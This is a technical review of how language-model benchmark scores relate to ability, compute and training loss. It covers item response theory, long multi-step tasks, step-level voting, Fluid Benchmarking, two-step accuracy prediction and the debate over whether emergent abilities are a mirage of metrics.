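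A plateau can also appear when success on some questions falls for a while as models grow. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets into three groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance stayed flat until both groups were improving, then rose sharply. The standard item formulas can't represent these temporary declines because they assume that greater ability always makes success more likely.

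A smooth curve can look like a jump if the models tested are too far apart, as with the first and last scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Steep item curves make this more likely. If the questions on the benchmark with all difficulties at 5 had a discrimination of 8 instead of 2, accuracy would rise from 12% to 88% within half a unit of ability, which takes about a threefold increase in compute. Models spaced tenfold apart in compute would then have an even chance of skipping that range. Testing more models, or more checkpoints of the same model, would help fill the gap.

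### Tasks that need every step right

Length also makes tasks harder. If a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. The same formula applies to a long calculation marked correct only if every digit is right.

| Chance of success on one step | Log-odds of one step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
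| 80% | 1.4 | 11% | about 0% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 35% | about 0% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 90% | 37% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points to the score on a one-step test, but about 55 on a ten-step test, where every step must be right. The contrast is smaller if ability is measured as the log-odds of getting one step right. On that scale, raising the score from 12% to 88% takes 4 units on the one-step test and 2.9 on the ten-step test, so the ten-step test has a somewhat steeper curve.

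Adding steps mainly moves the curve to the right. A model has an even chance of completing the ten-step task when it succeeds at each step 93% of the time, which takes 2.6 units more ability than an even chance on one step. Going from ten steps to a hundred moves the curve another 2.3 units. A benchmark whose tasks range from one step to a hundred therefore has a wide spread of difficulty even if every step is equally hard, and its curve will tend to be gradual. If all the tasks are a hundred steps long, scores will stay near zero until models are very reliable and then rise quickly.

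The formula can be badly wrong when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model attempts a set of ten-step tasks. It never makes a mistake on half of them, and on the other half it has an 80% chance of getting each step right. Its average step reliability is 90%, which gives a predicted success rate of 35%. Its actual success rate would be about 55%, the average of 100% and 11%.

Wan and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in practice. On tasks made up of 20 parts, the models' success rates on the separate parts predicted an overall pass rate of 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. Failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Of 219 failed runs, 169 did all the required work and went wrong only in the final answer, and 167 of those came from two of the simulated settings. How the long tasks were graded also explains part of the gap. The grader skipped some intermediate checks,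 and successful runs typically needed only 14 requests, so the models did not have to get 20 separate things right.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in each turn. The researchers then put mistakes into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

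This effect makes recovery less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, where every step follows a record without errors. Step reliability measured late in ordinary runs will be too low to use for p, since many of those steps come after a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declined somewhat even when the record was error-free, which makes a flawless run less likely than the formula predicts from the first step's reliability.

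In many real tasks, mistakes can be corrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect of correction in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a simple model of a 100-step task. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and while an error is present, each step has a 5% chance of making the whole task fail permanently. Without correction, the chance of avoiding permanent failure is about 10%. If the system has a 25% chance per step of noticing and fixing an error, that rises to about 60%. Reaching 60% without correction would require reducing the error rate to about a fifth of its original level.

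*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise argues that catching the first error matters more on long tasks than making fewer errors. How far that holds depends on whether errors can be undone. Wang and colleagues cite a coding system built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that drop may be because edits fail more often on harder problems.

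Voting can prevent errors from entering the work in the first place. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for repeated answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds of the step by k, which in item response theory means multiplying the step's discrimination by k. It makes a model far more reliable if its odds on the step are better than even, and less reliable if they are worse.

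If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives about a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. A small change in procedure can therefore raise task success abruptly with no change in the underlying model. Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes just over a million moves. The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent. Voting would not help with a step that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The team discarded answers with warning signs, such as formatting errors, partly to make these shared mistakes rarer.

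### The same training runs in accuracy and in ability

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy with estimated ability during training. They tested six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination by fitting the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 other models, separately for each benchmark.

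They scored the checkpoints in three ways. The first was plain accuracy on a random set of items, and the second estimated ability from a random set. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, also estimated ability but chose each new item to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, so the items got harder or easier depending on how well the checkpoint was answering.

The comparison used three measures. Rank error is the distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to test the same ability. Variation is how much the score moves up and down between checkpoints, relative to the total gain. Consistency of rise is the rank correlation between training progress and score, which equals 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint.

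| Measure | Items per benchmark | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error (lower is better) | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Consistency of rise (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
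| Consistency of rise (higher is better) | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Much of the reduction in rank error came from estimating ability, but most of the reduction in noise came from choosing the items. With 500 randomly chosen items, ability estimates varied slightly more than accuracy did.

The clearest example of saturation came from OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Over the last 30% of training, accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated without a clear upward trend, while ability estimated by Fluid Benchmarking kept rising. Over the whole run, the consistency of the rise was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for Fluid Benchmarking. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have decided that the last part of training added nothing.

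Stretching the vertical axis could not have produced that difference by itself. Under the Rasch formula, ability estimates from a fixed set of items rank the checkpoints in the same order as accuracy does, so the rank correlation, which measures how consistently scores rise, would not change. Any improvement must come from giving some items more weight or from choosing different ones. On HellaSwag with 100 items, averaged over the six models, the rank correlation was 0.88 for both accuracy and ability on random items. It was 0.98 for Fluid Benchmarking, which revealed the late progress by choosing harder items as the model improved.

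Fluid Benchmarking's advantage was smaller when accuracy was calculated from every item in a benchmark. Full-benchmark accuracy had an average consistency of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Fluid Benchmarking with 500 items, but it was still much noisier, at 23.8 against 4.9. Fluid Benchmarking also largely avoided mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. Its sets of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.01 known mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

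Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination also depend on the models used to make them. Truong and colleagues used models of at most 1 billion parameters and could not recover a reliable trend on HellaSwag. They attribute this to the items being too similar in difficulty and discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their formula to a different group of models and found HellaSwag items that were informative throughout training.

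An ability score that combines unlike benchmarks can also hide a decline. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks, the estimate for the model Amber-6.7B on TruthfulQA rose during training even though its accuracy on that test fell. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This mismatch is partly why they estimated a separate ability for each benchmark.

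Fluid Benchmarking delays saturation only while some items remain hard enough to be useful and researchers know how hard they are. The formula gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the original 102 models answered correctly. A stronger new model would quickly reach these items, and researchers could not tell from its score which were harder until they refitted the formula with answers from stronger models.

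## How training loss relates to ability and accuracy

Researchers can predict a large model's pretraining loss from smaller models much more reliably than they can predict its benchmark scores. To predict scores from loss, they need to know how much ability improves for a given fall in loss. That depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody can observe.

### Why ability follows the logarithm of reducible loss

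The usual scaling law relates pretraining loss L to training compute C:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the floor, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from training runs. The reducible loss is L − E. Taking logarithms gives:

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

Now suppose that ability rises by v units with each tenfold increase in compute. Replacing log C with its value from the line above gives:

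θ = constant − (v/α)·log₁₀(L − E)

Ability therefore increases linearly with the negative logarithm of the reducible loss. A given percentage cut in reducible loss always adds the same amount of ability, but a given absolute cut adds more as the loss gets closer to the floor.

This example assumes a floor of 1.7, a reducible loss of 0.30, an α of 0.05 and an ability that rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The last two columns show what a researcher would infer from the same losses if they assumed a floor of 1.6 or 1.8, with the first gain set to one unit.

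| Training compute, relative to the first model | Total loss | Reducible loss | Gain in ability | Inferred gain, floor at 1.6 | Inferred gain, floor at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.967 | 0.267 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.938 | 0.238 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.912 | 0.212 | 3 | 2.91 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.889 | 0.189 | 4 | 3.81 | 4.53 |

Total loss falls by less than 6% across the table, while ability rises by four units. That rise can raise the chance of success on an item from 12% to 88% if the item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty in the middle of that range.

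If ability were linear in the loss itself, the first tenfold increase would still add one unit, but the fourth would add only 0.7. The total gain could never exceed 9.2 units, because the loss can't go below its floor. But over the range in the table, the two assumptions give fairly similar totals of 3.4 and 4 units, so data from a narrow range of compute will often fit both.

A mistake about the floor can make steady progress look like it is slowing or accelerating. The last tenfold increase seems to add 0.90 units if the floor is set at 1.6, and 1.29 if it is set at 1.8. The mistake is hard to detect from the losses, because both floors fit them closely. A scaling law with a floor of 1.6 and an α of 0.035 matches all five losses to within about 0.001, and one with a floor of 1.8 and an α of 0.087 matches them to within about 0.003. The higher floor would be ruled out only after nine or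 ten tenfold increases, when the loss fell below 1.8.

Compute alone also doesn't determine the loss. A fuller version of the law uses the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + F/N^γ + G/D^δ

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this law reduces to the simpler one when developers divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The exponent α is then γδ/(γ + δ), so if γ and δ are both 0.1, α is 0.05. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, which results in a higher loss than the optimal split would give for the same compute.

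### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Two-step prediction estimates a model's loss from its size and training data, then estimates its accuracy from that loss. Meta used a version of this method to forecast how its Llama 3 models would do on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using small models that needed much less compute.

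Researchers trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two larger models. One of the larger models had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger ones.

The loss they predicted was not the average over ordinary text. It was a task loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the text of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The first step fitted the formula with N and D to each benchmark's task loss. The second fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints:

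accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, k sets the steepness, and a and b set the top and bottom of the curve.

For both targets, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from N and D in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points.

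ARC-Challenge scores were the hardest to predict, with errors of about 17% of the true score. Bhagia and colleagues reduced that error to 1.4% for the smaller target model by using the loss on general web text instead of the task loss. They still recommend task loss as a general rule, because web text may have little in common with a new benchmark.

The researchers also looked for a way to tell in advance which predictions would fail. Across ten benchmarks, the size of the fluctuations in task loss late in training had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the smaller target. That correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuations and the largest error. Among the other nine benchmarks, it is only about 0.3.

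The second step treats loss as the measure of ability, so it has the limit described above. As compute grows, task loss approaches its floor, and predicted accuracy approaches the curve's value at that floor, which may be below 100%. This could greatly affect forecasts far beyond the ladder, but it has little effect on those just beyond it.

The question format mattered too. Each model assigned a probability to the text of every possible answer, and the most probable answer counted as its choice. When models must instead give the letter of the right option, they do no better than chance until they have several billion parameters. In that format, accuracy barely rises across a ladder of small models, which makes the curve hard to estimate.

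### Estimating ability without the loss

Item response theory can predict accuracy without using the training loss. Two-step prediction needs seven fitted numbers for each combination of a training recipe and a benchmark. The item response method of Truong and colleagues needs two, for the straight line between ability and the logarithm of compute, plus item parameters that all the recipes share.

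The checkpoints came from 25 mixtures of training text, each used to train models of 14 sizes. The ten benchmarks contained 37,682 questions. After estimating the item parameters from models trained on five of the mixtures, the researchers needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the abilities of models trained on the other 20.

Ability rose roughly linearly on all ten benchmarks. The rise was also close to linear when Truong and colleagues estimated ability from right and wrong answers alone. A trend based only on the probability of the correct answer would be weak evidence, because that probability is closely related to the task loss, and a smooth trend in one nearly guarantees a smooth trend in the other.

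As a practical test, they used small models to predict which of two training mixtures would give the more accurate model at 1 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and MMLU, their method did about as well as two-step prediction based on the probability of the correct answer. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, but they found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

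Truong and colleagues attribute the failures on BoolQ, WinoGrande and HellaSwag to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. This can only be part of the explanation, because questions of equal difficulty are very informative about models whose ability is close to that difficulty. They become uninformative if they also discriminate poorly between models or are easy to guess, as BoolQ's yes-or-no questions are.

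In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar formula to the scores of several hundred finished models from many developers on 12 benchmarks. In their formula, a model's ability depends on the logarithm of its size, the logarithm of its training tokens and a term for its family, meaning models that share a design and training method. A curve whose lowest value is the score expected from guessing then converts ability into a benchmark score.

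The data supported four abilities rather than one, and they grew at different rates. Mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training text (coefficient 0.77) than on model size (0.43), while common-sense reasoning depended more on size (0.84) than on text (0.38). Models in a family are often trained on the same amount of text, so the estimates for text depend heavily on comparisons between families, which differ in many other ways.

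Cai and colleagues also predicted the scores of six models that they had left out of the fitting, using data from smaller models in the same families. Nearly all the scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were wide on GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning benchmarks where scores did not rise cleanly with size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Model size alone predicted scores poorly, explaining at most 52% of the variation on any task and 12% on Web of Lies, where some models give the same answer to every question.

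Kearns then let model size influence several latent abilities, which influenced the scores through a logistic curve. To test this, he took each task in turn, fitted the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when using size alone. An earlier method that summarises benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error averaged 1.47, but its difference from 1.16 could easily be due to chance.

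### Where the predictions fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. After a standard transformation of the loss, performance was close to a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to judge or suddenly improved.

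The text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same line relating loss to accuracy when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

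Small differences in set-up also affected the results. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in another that gave fewer answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a trend was visible in a study that covered a wider range of losses.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from scale. Pretraining loss and task loss depend on the probability of the right text, but multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong options, which change with scale too.

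Suppose a model puts 40% probability on the right answer to a four-option question. It answers correctly if it gives 20% to each of the other options, but incorrectly if it gives the remaining 60% to just one of them. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, even though its loss on the right answer is lower. For example, a small model might give 2% to the right answer and 1% to the most likely wrong one, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model that has learned what a plausible answer looks like might give 6% to the right answer and 7% to the wrong one. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8, but the larger model picks the wrong answer because it now has the higher probability.

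Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the options, that figure fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

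Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong options in the loss, which made some predictions better and others much worse. On MMLU, the error for the smaller target rose from 1.3% to 18.3% of the true score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but found that these probabilities could differ by several orders of magnitude between models that gave the right answer the same probability.

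### Why some predictions succeed and others fail

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line, but item response theory predicts one only over part of the range. Questions of nearly equal difficulty should give a flat line and then a steep rise, or no trend if every model's ability is far below that difficulty. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may therefore be consistent with item response theory, but not those on which performance fell as models improved, because the theory's standard formulas do not allow a decline.

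Averaging across questions also hides much of the unpredictability that Schaeffer and colleagues found. They measured correlations for single questions, where one tempting option can change the result, and they argue that such effects don't simply cancel out across a benchmark. Even so, Bhagia and colleagues found that average accuracy closely followed a common S-shaped curve on all eight of their benchmarks, with typical fitting errors of 0.4% to 2.6%. Within one training recipe, average accuracy seems predictable if the benchmark has enough questions, even though individual answers are unpredictable.

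How accurate a prediction must be depends on its purpose, as results on HellaSwag show. Bhagia and colleagues found it among the easiest benchmarks to predict, but Truong and colleagues found no useful trend on it. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the score of a much larger model trained in the same way as the smaller models in the ladder. Truong and colleagues had to rank models of one size that differed only in their training text, using 50 questions. An error of 2 points is small in the first task, but in the second it can put models in the wrong order if their scores are within 2 points of each other.

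Predictions are most successful when the models differ in nearly nothing except scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found that training data largely determined how losses on different texts and tasks were related. Model size, the method of splitting text into tokens and even large differences in architecture had little effect.

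Lourie and colleagues found that performance on some tasks did not follow a predictable trend even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites a case in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially in performance on other tasks.

Poorly tuned small models are another source of error. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues varied how many settings they tried for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not recover the scaling law for loss. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

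Small models were more sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than expected for its compute, which distorts the first step of a two-step prediction, from compute to loss. The second step, from loss to ability, may still hold because the model's lower ability can still match its higher loss.

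### How data, later training and reasoning shift the link

Within one recipe, the relation at the start of this section can be written as θ = u − w·log(L − E). The values of u and w may differ between recipes, and E changes whenever researchers measure the loss on a different text.

The relation between loss and ability depends on the training data, because pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any one ability. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text require arithmetic, and a new data mixture lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.005. Near the top of the first table, a fall of that size would correspond to about 0.15 units of ability, but the gain in arithmetic could be far larger. Another mixture might lower the average by the same amount because the model predicts ordinary prose slightly better, with no effect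 on arithmetic.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging losses across tokens discards useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. The improvement suggests that the pattern of losses matters as well as their average, though the network also had the advantage of not assuming a particular curve.

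Further training after pretraining can change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss or compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that teaching a model to follow instructions, or to give answers that people prefer, can shift its benchmark scores substantially. Cai and colleagues found that the chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models were clearly better than the originals at following instructions but differed little in the other three abilities. They treat the tuned versions of a model as a separate family because the effect of tuning is hard to predict.

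Reinforcement learning weakens the link for a similar reason, since it can raise success without lowering pretraining loss. If it added the same amount of ability to every model, it would change u but not the slope, w. If stronger models gained more from it, w would change too, and a line fitted to models trained without reinforcement learning would underestimate later progress.

Even a finished model can succeed more often if it gets more computation at the time of answering. The simplest method is to let it try a question several times. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

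1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and about a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Its pretraining loss is the same however many attempts it makes. The extra attempts are useful only if there is some way to recognise the right answer, such as running a program or checking a proof.

The effect of extra attempts depends on the chance of success per attempt, so they can't be treated as a fixed increase in ability. Ten attempts raise the log-odds of success by about 2.5 when the chance per attempt is 5%, but by about 6.9 when it is 50%. An item response model can account for this by first estimating p, the chance per attempt, for each question and then applying the formula for k attempts. Truong and colleagues did this for 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question.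 The abilities they estimated from one year's AIME, a mathematics competition, predicted how success would grow with more attempts on the next year's. They had removed questions that the models almost never solved, so the result provides little evidence about the hardest problems.

Longer reasoning is harder to connect to loss because it changes the chance of success on each attempt. Task loss measures how probable the right answer is immediately after the question. When a model works through a problem before answering, it writes a long text between the question and the answer, and two models with the same task loss may differ greatly in how much that text helps them.

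## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real

An emergent ability is one that smaller models seem to lack and larger ones have, with a jump in between that the smaller models' results did not predict. The evidence is usually a chart of test scores, and steady progress can make such a chart rise suddenly. People who say that abilities "emerge" may be making any of three claims:

- Scores rise steeply while ability rises smoothly.
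- Ability itself jumps between one model and the next larger one.
- Something changes abruptly while a single model is being trained.

These claims need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores jump but ability doesn't | The same answers show steady improvement under partial credit, or a bigger test finds rising success rates among models that seemed to score zero | A graded measure jumps at the same model size |
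| Ability jumps between models | Models of closely spaced sizes, each trained several times, fall into a weak group and a strong group at a particular size | The gap fills in when researchers train more sizes or repeat the training |
| Training contains abrupt changes | Closely spaced checkpoints show a rapid rise on a graded measure, together with a change inside the model | The rise spreads out when researchers look at more checkpoints |

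*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also recommends analyzing easy and hard questions separately, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold. It suggests varying the prompt as well, since the model may be learning the task from worked examples there.

### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from five families of language models. In each example, scores stayed close to chance up to some amount of training compute and then rose well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored near zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA in versions with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with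 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

One of the examples, Word in Context, had already misled forecasters. It tests whether a model understands how a word is being used. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues thought the model size needed for an ability could change, since better training data could let smaller models gain it. They also knew that scoring rules could hide progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the right answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat. But they called scoring rules at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model chose between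 options and there were no partly correct solutions to reward. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

### The mirage argument

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that marking rules and small tests could produce these jumps without any sudden change in the models. The argument has four premises:

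1. As models grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The chance of getting each token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. Common marking rules turn this smooth rise into a sharper one, by requiring every token to be right or by giving credit only when the right option has the highest probability.
4. Tests are often too small to detect low success rates, and there are too few large models to fill in the curve.

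If the loss per token is ℓ, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ). By the pⁿ formula for tasks that need every step right, the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−nℓ). Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, but use the formula as an approximation. They compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. That distance is roughly n(1 − e^(−ℓ)).

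In this invented example, answers are five tokens long and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters, relative to the first model | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

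On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost always score zero. Someone marking only complete answers would see no progress for roughly the first tenfold increase and then a rapid climb, even though the number of wrong tokens was falling throughout.

The formula explains a late rise better than a sudden one. For the share of complete answers to go from 10% to 90%, the loss has to shrink by a factor of about 22, however long the answers are. Longer answers therefore delay the rise but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. In this example, the rise takes more than a 10,000-fold increase in parameters. It would look sudden only if the models were widely spaced in size or the loss on that task fell unusually fast.

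The models in the original reports were widely spaced in size. Schaeffer and colleagues could test four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. In the invented example, if the model after the second were 26 times as large, the score would rise from 2% to 22% in a single step.

The first premise is the most doubtful, because scaling laws describe average loss over a large body of text. That average can fall smoothly even if loss on a particular task, such as addition, drops suddenly. In that case, there would still be a jump even if the rest of the argument were right.

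### What the experiments showed

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument by giving the GPT-3 models two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples each time. When they marked answers right or wrong, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would need to be edited to correct them, the improvement was smooth.

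Making the test larger also removed the apparent jump. With more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. The evidence from the larger test is harder to dismiss than the first result because the marking rule stayed the same.

A model earns partial credit for writing an answer of the right length with a plausible first digit, even if it can't carry digits. A smooth decline in the number of edits needed to correct models' answers could therefore reflect several skills, some of which the models learned suddenly.

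Schaeffer and colleagues next tested which metrics produce jumps. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, and they calculated an "emergence score" for combinations of task, metric and model family by dividing the total range of results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a score of 4, while results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 give a score of 40. High scores appeared under at most 5 of the 39 metrics.

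A separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities contained jumps under only four metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps came from two of them, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice grade gives a point when the right option has the highest probability.

The 92% figure is the share of reported jumps that appeared under those two metrics, not the share that disappeared under another one. If most tasks in BIG-Bench use these two metrics, most real jumps would appear under them too. The more convincing evidence is that the benchmark often scores one task in several ways, and the other scores usually showed no jump. Chance may also explain some of the reported jumps, because more than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families allow tens of thousands of combinations.

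Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on tasks that had shown jumps under the multiple choice grade metric. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

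The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they can't establish that metrics created the jumps in language models. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric.

### The replies

Critics mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or when the model makes only one prediction.

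The most detailed evidence for this comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. The main comparison used checkpoints from three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

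On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the mathematics test GSM8K. The threshold was strikingly similar for multiple-choice exams and for word problems with free-form answers.

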